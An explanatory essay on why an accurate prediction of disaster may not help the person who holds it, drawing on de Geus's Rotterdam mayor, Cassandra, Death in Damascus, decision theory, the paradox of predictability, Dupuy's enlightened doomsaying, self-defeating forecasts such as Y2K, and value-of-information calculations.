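# Why foreseeing a catastrophe may not help the person who foresees it: the limits of acting on accurate predictions

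## What does it mean to say that foresight may not help?

To say that foresight may not help is to say that a person with an accurate prediction of a disaster may be no safer than someone who never had it. This report calls anyone with such a prediction a seer, whether it came from a weather model, a spy or a god. Writers on business planning, weather forecasting and disaster relief have each tried to explain how a seer can predict a disaster correctly and still suffer it.

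Management writers still retell a version of the claim from Arie de Geus, who spent 38 years at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell and ended as its group planning coordinator, according to a *strategy+business* review of his book *The Living Company* (1997). In a passage of the book reproduced on the website Conversational Leadership, de Geus asks the reader to imagine visiting the mayor of Rotterdam in 1920 with complete knowledge of the next 25 years. The mayor hears about German hyperinflation, the crash of 1929, the Depression, the rise of Nazism, the bombing of his city centre and the wrecking of his port. He seems to believe all of it, and asks what his visitor would reasonably expect him to do. De Geus reports that the discussion groups he put this question to always answered that the mayor would do nothing, because he would have "neither the courage nor the powers of persuasion" to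 make decisions on that scale.

The groups may have given up too soon. On 14 May 1940 German aircraft dropped nearly 100,000 kilograms of bombs on Rotterdam in thirteen minutes. They destroyed more than 24,000 homes and left nearly 80,000 people homeless, according to the Maritiem Museum's *The bombing of Rotterdam*. More than 800 people died, according to *Rotterdam*, a page from nsdoku, Munich's documentation centre on the Nazi period. A mayor could not have stopped the hyperinflation or the Nazi party, but one who knew the date could have tried to empty the centre the day before, though the fighting between Dutch and German troops over the bridges would have made that difficult. One who knew only the year could have dug shelters and moved the city's archives. Evacuation or shelters might have saved many of the people who died, though not the buildings. De Geus's reason is therefore narrower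 than his conclusion, because it concerns only what officials dare to do and can persuade others to do, not whether anything was worth doing.

De Geus told the story again in Berlin, this time about the mayor of Dresden in 1919. *Long-Term Thinking in a Changing Society* (de Geus, 2004) credits it to Pierre Wack, who pioneered scenario planning at Shell. (The visitor in this version dates the destruction of Dresden to 1944, but it happened in February 1945.) The audience met his question with silence, which de Geus took to mean that people would not dare to act even on a certain forecast. The silence is weak evidence for that, and his recollections of Shell are better evidence. The company's planners had described the oil price rise of the 1970s one or two years ahead, and the board sometimes applauded their presentations. Yet in 1982 the chairman told de Geus that he could not think of one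 decision the board had taken because of them. This is only de Geus's memory of a remark, but it comes from inside a company that had paid for the forecasts and had good reason to use them.

### Cassandra's other problems

The older example is Cassandra, the Trojan princess of Greek myth. Apollo gave her true prophecy, but after she broke a promise to him, he made sure that nobody would believe her. People now call an expert whom everyone ignores a Cassandra. But in Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, disbelief is only part of her trouble. The Greek commander Agamemnon has brought her home from the war as a captive, and his wife Clytemnestra is about to kill them both. In Herbert Weir Smyth's 1926 translation, Cassandra tells the elders of the city that since her offence "I could persuade no one of anything", and they reply that to them, at least, her prophecies seem true enough.

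The elders believe Cassandra but do not understand her, so their belief does not help her. Later in the scene, in the text on Perseus, Tufts University's digital library, she tells them plainly that they will look upon Agamemnon dead. They beg her not to say such things, then ask what man is behind the plot, although she has just been describing a woman. Understanding might not have helped her either, since she is a slave in a foreign city and her killer is on the other side of the door. She says herself that it is "all one" whether they believe her. The elders point out that whoever goes last at least gains time, but she has no use for it and goes in.

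Cassandra's foresight gives her some control over how she meets her death, though it does not keep her safe. *Prophecy on the Banks of the Acheron*, a study of the scene, stresses that she answers Clytemnestra with silence and walks to the door when she chooses. People with a terminal diagnosis may recognise this kind of benefit.

### From a true prediction to safety

For a true prediction to make a seer safer, six things have to go right.

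1. The seer trusts the prediction enough to act on it.
2. The seer knows roughly when the harm will come.
3. Some act is available that would change the result for the better.
4. The seer can pay for that act, in money, effort, reputation or whatever else it costs.
5. Anyone whose help the act requires agrees to give it.
6. The seer, and whoever is helping, carries the act out correctly.

De Geus's mayor passes the first step but fails at the fourth and fifth, because he will not risk his career on the prediction and could not persuade the city to act even if he did. Cassandra trusts her predictions and knows their timing, but she has no way to act on them herself and no one will act for her. More recent cases fail at other steps. Rita McGrath's newsletter piece *Why even great predictions don’t create great solutions*, published in Thought Sparks, retells the Rotterdam story and mentions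 two of them. One is the earthquake that may strike the Cascadia fault zone in the Pacific Northwest. She puts the chance at one in three over the next 50 years, which leaves the date uncertain. The other is the music companies, which all saw digital music coming. Their obstacle was likely cost, because they would have had to undercut their very profitable CDs.

Since the seer needs every step, the chances multiply. Write p₁ for the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ for the chance that the second succeeds given that the first has, and so on. The chance of getting from prediction to safety is then

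P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six steps has a 90% chance, P is about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. If any step has a zero chance, P is zero, so a more accurate prediction does not help someone who cannot leave the building.

This arithmetic is an illustration, and in some ways it is too pessimistic. A plan can partly succeed, as when an evacuation gets half the people out. Some plans also need fewer steps, since a seer who can drive out of town doesn't have to persuade anyone. Most important, a seer can often try more than one plan. Suppose that in the 80% case the seer has a second plan, which relies on the same trust and the same date but otherwise succeeds or fails independently of the first. The chance that at least one of them works rises from 26% to about 42%. One failed step is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of a particular plan, but the prediction itself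 has no benefit only if every plan the seer could have made fails.

Disaster agencies also design their systems on the understanding that an accurate forecast may not be enough. The United Nations definition of an early warning system, on PreventionWeb, has four components: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Under the heading "More than just a prediction", *Basics of early warning*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNISDR), explains that failure in one component can mean failure of the whole system. Basher (2006) locates the typical failures in communication and preparedness, so forecasting is apparently not the component that usually fails. His example is Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005. He adds that, in that case, the public and politicians had also never fully grasped the risk.

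### What the forecast leaves out

The visitor told the mayor what would happen, but not what would happen if the mayor did something else. Much of the story's force comes from that omission.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place" from prophecies of the form "Y will take place". For a seer, the X that matters is usually something people can do or refrain from doing. From here on, a conditional forecast is one that states what will happen if someone does or does not take a stated course of action. An unconditional forecast states what will happen whatever anyone does on hearing it.

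Popper thought that science mostly yields conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold. They can know this only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so in his view no scientific method could produce the 25-year forecast that de Geus gives the mayor by magic.

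Rotterdam in 1940 shows how a prediction might have helped more if it had included what to do. The German command had told the city to surrender or be bombed, and according to the Maritiem Museum, the raid went ahead because of poor communication. Suppose the visitor had said, "If word of the surrender has not reached the German command by noon on 14 May, bombers will destroy the centre." If true, that warning would have helped the city more than the whole vivid history, because people would have known to get word to the Germans by noon.

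Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, which the European Union's Joint Research Centre reproduces in *Climate projection*, a projection differs from a prediction because it depends on a scenario of future emissions, whose assumptions may or may not come true. A government can use a set of projections to compare the results of different emission paths, which it could not do with only a prediction of the temperature in 2100.

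An unconditional forecast can still be useful. Nobody can divert a hurricane, so a forecast of its landfall is effectively unconditional, but it leaves open who will be in the storm's path. Whether foresight helps therefore depends largely on whether the person has foreseen the hazard (bombs will fall on the centre) or their own harm (you will die there). Someone who has foreseen only the hazard may still be able to avoid the harm. Whether someone who has foreseen their own harm can avoid it is a question of logic as much as of planning.

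According to McGrath, De Geus's own remedy was for managers to ask what they would do if a given thing happened, instead of what will happen to them. Managers then treat the event as fixed and look for actions to take, which is the third step on the list. This can also help with the sixth step, since people who have rehearsed a response are more likely to get it right. Scenario planning grew out of such questions and is still used. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it critical for strategists in unsettled times. But the Shell chairman's complaint shows that a company can do it very well without making any decisions.

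### Accurate, useful, and useful to whom

Meteorologists have had to be careful about this because people judge them on accuracy and employ them for something else. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways for a forecast to be good. It can match the forecaster's real judgement, which he called consistency. It can match what then happens, which he called quality. And it can bring some benefit to the people who make decisions with it, which he called value. "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" is how he put the last point, in a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set at the head of their article. One of their examples is a commuter wondering whether to take an umbrella. A flawless rain forecast is worth nothing to a commuter who carries one every day, and nothing to a commuter who does not own one. It helps only the person whom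 it moves from a worse choice to a better one. The reverse also happens. A flood forecast that misses the water level by half a metre has poor quality, and it has great value if it gets a family upstairs. (How to put a number on value is a question for decision theory.)

Foresight can help the person who has it much more or much less than it helps their neighbours. As a private citizen, the mayor could sell his house in the centre and move his family elsewhere by 1940, at modest cost and without persuading anyone outside the household. As mayor, he needs a council, a budget, successors who keep up the plan for twenty years, and tens of thousands of residents willing to leave when he says so. De Geus says explicitly that he has "people with real responsibilities" in mind, so his answer should not be applied to people who only have themselves to move.

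Foresight can also help other people without helping the person who has it, so a claim that it did or did not help should specify whom. Cassandra could not save herself, but if the elders had understood her, they might have warned Agamemnon. A doctor who recognises the first case of an epidemic in her own body may save a city even if she dies of the disease.

### The strong claim and the weak one

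The statement that foresight may not help can mean two things. The strong claim is that nothing a person does in response to correctly foreseeing a disaster will leave that person better off. The weak claim is that foresight alone is not enough, because the other steps have to succeed as well.

De Geus writes as if he had established the strong claim, but his evidence supports only the weak one. The mayor in his example fails for lack of courage and influence, and some mayors have more of both. The comment that Conversational Leadership adds beneath the passage supports the strong claim even less. It imagines a time traveller from 2120 who describes the damage done by global warming, and it concludes that even with perfect knowledge "we rarely have the ability to act". "Rarely" implies that we sometimes can act, which contradicts the strong claim. The comment also blames a lack of ability,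 which is a different problem from a lack of courage and has different remedies.

The weak claim has wide support, including from people who think highly of foresight. Sherman and Feller, in *The Foresight Dialectic*, hold that foresight is most valuable for changing the future rather than predicting it, and that it can make a prediction of harm false only if people "adapt and take corrective action". Hardly anyone would dispute the weak claim, so it becomes informative only when someone shows with evidence which steps fail, how often, and what repairing them would take.

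The strong claim is riskier because a single seer who escaped in time disproves it as a general rule. Its defenders can limit it to particular cases in which circumstances ruled out every act, as they did for Cassandra at the palace door. Or they can argue that circumstances don't matter. If the prediction is true, the disaster will happen, so it seems that no act of the seer's could prevent it. Cassandra reasons this way too when she says, "What is to come, will come."

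## If a prediction is true, can anyone act to make it false?

Cassandra's reasoning is a short version of what ancient philosophers called the idle argument, so called because anyone who accepted it would stop making an effort. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate* (44 BC) with the case of a sick man. Either he is fated to recover or he is fated not to, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so calling one is pointless.

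Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he thought this was a bad argument. According to Cicero, he replied that some events are fated together. It cannot be fated that Laius will have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, the sick man's recovery may be fated together with the doctor's visit.

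The mistake is in the words "whether or not". If it is true that the man will recover, it does not follow that he would have recovered without a doctor. Cassandra makes the same mistake. If a prediction of disaster is true, nobody will prevent the disaster, but somebody may still be able to. If someone did prevent it, the prediction would have been false from the start.

Chrysippus's reply is less helpful to someone who already knows how things will turn out. Suppose an oracle who is never wrong tells the man that he will die of this illness. He can respond to the prediction because he has heard it. But if he calls a doctor and recovers, the oracle was wrong. So if the oracle is never wrong, he will not call, or the doctor will not come, or the treatment will fail. This leaves the question of what he should do.

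### Death in Damascus

The best-known case of this kind comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo.

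Gibbard and Harper then give the man more information. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at the stated time. The book is compiled in advance from very reliable predictions of where people will go. The man knows that he has an appointment tomorrow but not in which city.

| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
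|---|---|---|
| He stays in Damascus | He dies | He lives |
| He flees to Aleppo | He lives | He dies |

Nothing he does now will change the book, so if he could read the entry he would go to the other city and live. He cannot, and his only clue is his own inclination. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, counts living as 1 and dying as 0, and treats the predictions as perfect to keep the sums simple. Write q for the man's confidence that he will end up in Aleppo. Then q is also the chance that the book names Aleppo, so:

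Value of staying = q

Value of fleeing = 1 − q

Suppose he is 90% sure that he will flee. The book then probably lists Aleppo, so staying is worth 0.9 and fleeing only 0.1. He decides to stay, but once he is 90% sure that he will, the book probably lists Damascus, and the two values swap. Each time he settles on a city, he gains evidence that Death is waiting there.

These calculations use causal decision theory, in which the value of an act depends on what it would cause. In its main rival, evidential decision theory, the value depends on how good it would be to learn that one had done the act. If the man learns that he is in either city, he learns that he is about to die. An evidential decision theorist would therefore be indifferent between the cities, and would stay if the camel cost anything.

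According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, the standard causal reply is to allow mixed strategies. The man can toss a coin to choose a city. If he expects to go to each with a 50% chance, staying and fleeing are both worth 0.5, and he no longer has a reason to change his mind. But the coin gives him an even chance of surviving only if Death can't predict it. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) objects that a causal decision theorist would pay nothing to use such an unpredictable coin, because at any value of q, one of the two cities already looks worth at least 0.5 by the causal calculation. Yet people who toss the coin survive half the time, while people who choose for themselves nearly always die.

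The philosopher Schwarz describes a harder version, in which Death is right only 60% of the time but his sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. The man should surely pick a city, yet whichever he picks, he will have reason to prefer the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats problems like this as fatal to both theories and proposes a third, functional decision theory. Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere anyone has modelled it, including in Death's book. In the original problem, the man then concludes that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he stays in Damascus and saves the price of a camel.

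Gallow thinks this sort of resignation is partly an illusion. If you were watching a friend in the man's position and knew where Death was, you would think the choice mattered, because your friend would die in one city and survive in the other, and they are able to go to either.

None of the theories gives the man what he needs most, the name of the city. The missing name also explains the original story. If Death had said "I am coming for you tomorrow in Aleppo", the man would have stayed in Damascus and missed the appointment. Death's expectation came true because he gave the day but not the place, and that warning sent the man to Aleppo.

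### News from the future

Gallow's paper is about foreknowledge in a strict sense, meaning a belief about the future caused by the events it predicts. A time traveller or a working crystal ball could supply such a belief, but a weather forecast could not, because it is caused by today's measurements rather than tomorrow's storm.

Foreknowledge in this sense can be useful. In one of Gallow's cases, someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. The bet is worth $25 on average, so you would normally take it. Then an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. You cannot make it land heads, but you can refuse the bet and keep your $50, just as you can leave town before a hurricane you cannot stop.

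Deciding what to do is harder when the oracle tells you about something that depends partly on you. In a case that Gallow calls STICKER, Santa has left two presents under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and it doesn't affect who opens which. The oracle tells you that the present you put the sticker on contains the toy.

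Gallow argues that you have no reason to put the sticker on your own present, though nearly everyone feels that they should. Santa has already packed the presents, so the sticker can only change what you believe is in yours. Suppose you had looked inside both presents, and your sister could pay $90 to put the sticker on hers. You would think she was wasting her money, whatever you had seen. Gallow concludes that people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over the world.

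The same mistake is possible with a disaster. Suppose a reliable oracle says that the only house left standing after a flood will be the one with a blue door. Painting your door blue would give you grounds for hope, but it would not protect your house from the flood. Evidential decision theorists would still paint the door, and so would followers of a theory that Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016 for decisions with foreknowledge. By Gallow's calculation, Hitchcock's theory gives the sticker a value of 1 on your own present and 0 on your sister's.

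People can also make the opposite mistake, and think that they have no control over an event because they have no control over their belief about it. Gallow's example is a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 10% without armour and 90% with it, but armour would cost his life's savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. It is tempting to say that he should keep his money. But if he buys the armour and survives, the armour very probably saved him. Chrysippus would have said that the survival was fated together with the armour. (On Gallow's figures, causal decision theory favours buying if the pauper is already more than 20% sure that he will buy, and otherwise favours keeping the money. Gallow counts this dependence on self-prediction as a flaw in the theory.)

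A bad prediction can tempt people in the same way. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, and that almost nothing else blackens them. An oracle tells someone deciding whether to smoke that a future medical test will find their lungs blackened. Reuben Stern, who introduced a version of this case, thought that the person might as well smoke. Gallow disagrees. If the person smokes, the smoking blackens their lungs and may well kill them. If they refuse, they gain evidence that the oracle was wrong or that they misheard. Gallow seems to be right. A seer who treats a bad prediction as settled may make it come true.

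### A device that does the opposite

A simple machine suggests that we cannot always give a true prediction to someone who is able to act on it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light, which a beginner could program. If you enter the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if you enter red, it flashes green, so whichever prediction you enter is false.

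In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws fix everything that happens later, this intelligence should be able to predict what the box will do. But if it has to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

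*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the paradox to two equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. An accurate prediction requires P = A, but a device that does the opposite of what is predicted ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution, however fast the computer or good the data.

They think the problem arises because a prediction made inside the universe is a physical event with effects of its own. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions had no effect on it, could predict what the box will do. In a sense, the predictor inside could too. If it enters 0 by default when it fails to find a correct answer, it can work out that the device will do 1, but it cannot give the device that prediction. Most predictions avoid this problem because the predictor has a negligible effect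 on the thing predicted, as when someone calculates Jupiter's orbit.

Ismael agrees that such interference matters, but thinks the perfect predictor was never possible. To be certain about even the next second, a predictor would need to know everything that might reach the box within that second, and that nothing else could reach it. Nothing travels faster than light, so information about some of those influences cannot have arrived yet. No one inside the universe can therefore have all the information that fixes the future. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst finds this solution inadequate and defends an earlier one of Ismael's, in which the laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, including in the future.

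Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to logic, deriving it from Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, as Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could build a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. Takács agrees with Gijsbers and adds that once a predictor affects the thing it predicts, the two form a single system, so the predictor is trying to predict itself. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that Gijsbers's example works but depends on rather artificial conditions, and that in other examples everyone can calculate what will happen.

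For the box with two lights, Rummens and Cuypers have the better explanation. An engineer who knows the wiring can predict what the box will do with any input, without knowing anything about distant stars or solving any undecidable problem. The engineer could even write down the right answer and seal it in an envelope. The only impossible thing is to show the box the right answer. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no implications for determinism. The conclusions about seers are the same whether or not that is correct.

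A seer who foresees their own actions, however, is both the predictor and the device, so they cannot hide the prediction from the person it is about. Takács's point about self-prediction applies best to this case. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions of their own behaviour. A person who is told that they will board a certain train can go along with this or stay at home. If they are able and determined to stay at home, nobody can correctly tell them that they will board it.

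### Which visions survive being seen?

If people can refuse what they foresee, perhaps the only futures they can foresee are ones they would not refuse. An argument for this goes by the name of the principle of satisfying foreknowledge. Suppose someone who always chooses the act with the highest expected value knows that they will take act a\*, with result o\*. If some other act a′ had an equal or higher expected value, they would have a reason to take it, and then the foreknowledge would have been false. So, the argument concludes, for every alternative a′:

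EU(a′) < EU(a\*)

Here EU is expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. The foreseen act only has to look better than the alternatives to the person who has foreseen it, and need not lead to the best possible result.

Three games with boxes show how this works. In each of them, a player foresees opening box 1 and finding it empty.

| What the player believes is in the three boxes | Expected value of switching to another box | Can the vision be foreknowledge? |
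|---|---|---|
| $100 in one, nothing in the other two | $50 | No, because the player would switch |
| $100 in one, nothing in one, a bomb in one | Terrible, because the other two boxes hold the bomb and the money | Yes, because the player would rather open the empty box |
| $100 in one, nothing in the other two, but all three are really empty | $50, as far as the player knows | No, and no other vision of opening a box can be true foreknowledge either |

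The second game is more relevant to disasters. The player foresees a disappointment and can do no better than accept it, because the vision shows which box is empty but not which of the others would kill them. If foreknowledge works like this, a true vision of one's own misfortune doesn't help, because a vision that led the person to avoid the misfortune would not be true.

The most obvious problem with the derivation is that it assumes people always take the best option they can see, and real people sometimes don't. Gallow describes a person who can have either $1 or $100 and hears from an oracle that they will take the $1. They should take the $100. If they take the $1 anyway, the oracle was right, and they knew in advance that they would make the worse choice. A smoker might foresee lighting the next cigarette in the same way.

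The strict inequality is also too strong and should be ≤. If a player knows that all three boxes are empty, opening box 1 is no better than opening box 2, but the player has no reason to switch, so the vision can be true. The argument also depends on people succeeding in what they try to do, but someone may foresee a fall, try hard to avoid it, and slip.

People also judge their options by what they believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. In the Greek story, Oedipus hears that he will kill his father and marry his mother, so he leaves Corinth, where he thinks his parents live, and meets and kills his real father on the road. He hated the future he foresaw and tried to avoid it, but he was mistaken about how to do so. The argument also allows for a vision that omits useful details, as Death did when he gave the day but not the city.

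With these corrections, the principle is much weaker. If someone sees a prediction of their own harm and it still comes true, then they had no better option, or they had one but did not notice it, did not take it, or tried it and failed. This roughly repeats the list of steps from prediction to safety, and it does not make foresight useless.

Looking only at predictions that came true can make foresight seem less useful than it is. Suppose that 100 people each receive a sound warning that they will come to harm if they carry on as they are. Sixty change course and escape the harm, but the other 40 cannot. Someone who later collects only the predictions of harm that came true will find 40 people who foresaw harm and did not escape it. They may conclude that foresight never helps, because the 60 people it helped are missing from the collection. Stories about doomed seers, Cassandra's included,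 may be persuasive partly because of this kind of selection.

### Prophets who hope to be wrong

In the Bible, God sends Jonah to announce that the city of Nineveh will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away, but eventually delivers the message. The people of Nineveh repent, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he expected this and did not want to become a false prophet.

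The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a prophet whose warning averts a catastrophe deserves credit. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in a passage which Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Jonas added that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards if things turned out less badly than they had predicted, since their warnings may be the reason.

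Dupuy wants to know how a prophet can make people take a disaster seriously enough to prevent it. He thinks people often fail to act because they cannot believe in a catastrophe even when they know it is coming. They picture time as a tree with many branches and assume that they will end up on a safe one. He prefers the approach of Noah in a parable by Günther Anders. Tired of warning people who ignore him, Noah puts on mourning clothes. When a crowd asks who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that Noah's prediction "may become false".

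Dupuy calls this approach "enlightened doomsaying" and the view of time behind it "projected time". In projected time, the future is as fixed as the past, but it forms a loop with the present. People's actions now cause the future, and what they foresee of it guides those actions. *Diabolical Diagramming* reconstructs how a prophecy could be true in such a world and still help avert what it foretells.

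1. The prophet picks a moment after the expected catastrophe, and treats that moment as the fixed point.
2. The prophet announces today that by then the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place, without giving a date.
3. People accept this as a fact about their future and act on it.
4. If the moment arrives and there has been no catastrophe, the announcement becomes false from then on, although it was true when the prophet made it.

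This is consistent, but only because a statement about a fixed date can be true today and false later. Listeners who understand the arrangement will realise that the catastrophe may never happen, as they already believed when they pictured time as a tree. Those who do not may be more frightened, but then the prophet has misled them. Dupuy admits something close to this in his 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*. His prophet uses a ruse, announcing a future that seems independent of what people do but already takes their reactions into account. He writes that the ruse works even better if people do not know they are part of it. He also describes a more democratic version, in which a group openly agrees on a future and uses it to coordinate, as French planners did with their five-year plans.

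Dupuy shares another worry, that people who believe a catastrophe is certain may give up. His article attacks the French "collapsologists", among them Yves Cochet, who wrote that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030. Dupuy thinks such certainty discourages action and so makes collapse more likely. Some collapsologists credit him with the idea that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to treat it as certain, which he rejects as absurd. He proposes announcing a future that contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance, with as little weight as possible on the catastrophe. His model is the nuclear near misses of the Cold War. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, concluded that the world had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected people by keeping them afraid.

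*Diabolical Diagramming* objects that enlightened doomsaying requires people to agree on a vision of the future, but some powerful people profit from the present course and may hope to shelter themselves from the results. Everyone else may then lose heart. The paper also cites the scholar Benoît Pelopidas, who observed that people who notice how hard the method is to put into practice may do nothing and hope for luck. Dupuy concedes that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action. Its central psychological claim is that people respond better to a fixed future than to an avoidable one, and he supports this mostly with parables.

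### When a warning succeeds

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that a public prediction can change what happens because it becomes part of the situation. In his example, Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable, but socialist preaching helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process. Merton later called such forecasts suicidal prophecies, the opposite of self-fulfilling ones. A warning can also hasten what it warns against, as some people think has happened with AI.

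The year 2000 computer problem shows how a self-defeating prediction can damage the reputation of the people who make it. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. The US Department of Commerce estimated that repairs in the United States alone cost about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

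Their conclusion does not follow, since New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the repairs had succeeded or the danger had been exaggerated. Critics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs answered that those countries used a lot of software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The fault was certainly real where it remained. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and around 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. It is much less certain that the repairs were worth everything people spent on them.

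Conditional forecasts avoid the logical part of the problem. If the experts said "these systems will fail unless someone repairs them", the repairs did not make the forecast wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for climate change, pandemics and other dangers that governments respond to. An expert can also use them to say how bad things would be without a response and how bad they are likely to be with one, and so can raise alarm while staying accurate.

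Publishing an unconditional forecast can make it inaccurate if people respond to it. Suppose a town takes more precautions when the published chance of a disastrous flood is higher, so that the real chance is 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the published chance. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the town prepares and the real chance falls to 32%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the town takes fewer precautions and the real chance is 68%. The only forecast that remains accurate after the town responds is 50%, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

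So an accurate unconditional forecast does exist here. A reader commented on the article that there will always be at least one if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. There may be none if people respond abruptly. Suppose the town evacuates only when the published chance of a disaster is at least 50%, and that the real chance is 20% with an evacuation and 80% without one. Any forecast of 50% or more then makes the real chance 20%, and any lower forecast makes it 80%, so no forecast is right, as with the box with two lights.

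Even where an accurate figure exists, it may not be the best one to publish. Publishing the inaccurate forecast of 80% lowers the town's chance of disaster to 32%, compared with 50% under the accurate forecast of 50%. A forecaster who cares about the town therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice. The conditional forecast, "80% if you do nothing, 20% if you take every precaution", is accurate whatever the town decides, and it shows how much precautions would reduce the risk.

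Dupuy knows that conditional forecasts involve no paradox. His example is Bison futé, a French traffic service that announces how bad the roads would be if drivers did not change their plans. He objects that such an announcement is not a prophecy, and he doubts that people will feel its urgency. His doubt is a reason to think about how to present a forecast, but it does not make conditional forecasts less accurate.

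The year 2000 problem exposed a weakness in these forecasts. Once people have taken precautions, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the most important half of the forecast goes untested. The best available check is to compare similar places that did and did not act, but the argument about Italy shows how hard that can be.

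## How much is a correct prediction worth to the person who holds it?

A town that faces an 80% chance of flooding if it does nothing, and 20% if it takes every precaution, still has to decide whether the precautions are worth their price. It may also wonder how much it should have paid for the forecast. The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the standard method for calculating this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is how well a person can expect to do if they choose after learning something, minus how well they can expect to do if they choose without learning it. That value is the most they should pay for the information.

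In Howard's example, a building firm bidding for a contract could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. Suppose the work would cost the firm 500, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 800 or 1,000. Without the spy, the firm does best to bid just under 800, which is certain to win and earns 300. (A bid just under 1,000 would earn 500, but only half the time.) With the spy, the firm earns 300 when the lowest rival bid is 800 and 500 when it is 1,000, an average of 400, so the spy is worth 100.

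In symbols, write a for an act, x for what the person might learn, U for how good the result is, and E for an average weighted by probability:

Value of information = E[max over a of E(U | a, x)] − max over a of E(U | a)

In the first term, the person can pick a different act for each x, while in the second they must pick a single act for all x.

Now suppose the work would cost the firm 1,100. The firm would not bid, whatever the spy reported, so the report would be worth nothing to it despite being as accurate as before. Information is worth nothing whenever no possible finding would change the choice. According to *Techniques for Engineering Decisions*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, the value of information is never negative, because at worst the person makes the decision they would have made anyway, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information. Both limits assume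 that the person makes the best possible use of what they learn.

The amount of information in a prediction is a poor guide to its value. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper on military planning, Washburn imagines a gunner looking at a tank that is 90% likely to be an enemy's and 10% likely to be friendly. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Information is usually measured by how much uncertainty a message removes. By that measure, learning whether the serial number is odd or even provides 1 bit and learning whose tank it is provides only 0.469 bits, but the gunner needs to know whose tank it is. Washburn also reports an American general's worry that soldiers with more information might "just die smarter", and says that information is worthless to anyone without the power to use it.

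Cassandra's prediction at the palace door is close to worthless to her by Howard's measure, although the measure counts every choice she has left, including how to meet her death.

### Protect, or take the chance

Weather forecasters use a simple version of this calculation called the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. On each occasion, a person can pay a cost C to protect themselves, or do nothing and lose L if bad weather comes. Paying for protection whenever the chance of bad weather is above C/L gives the lowest average expense.

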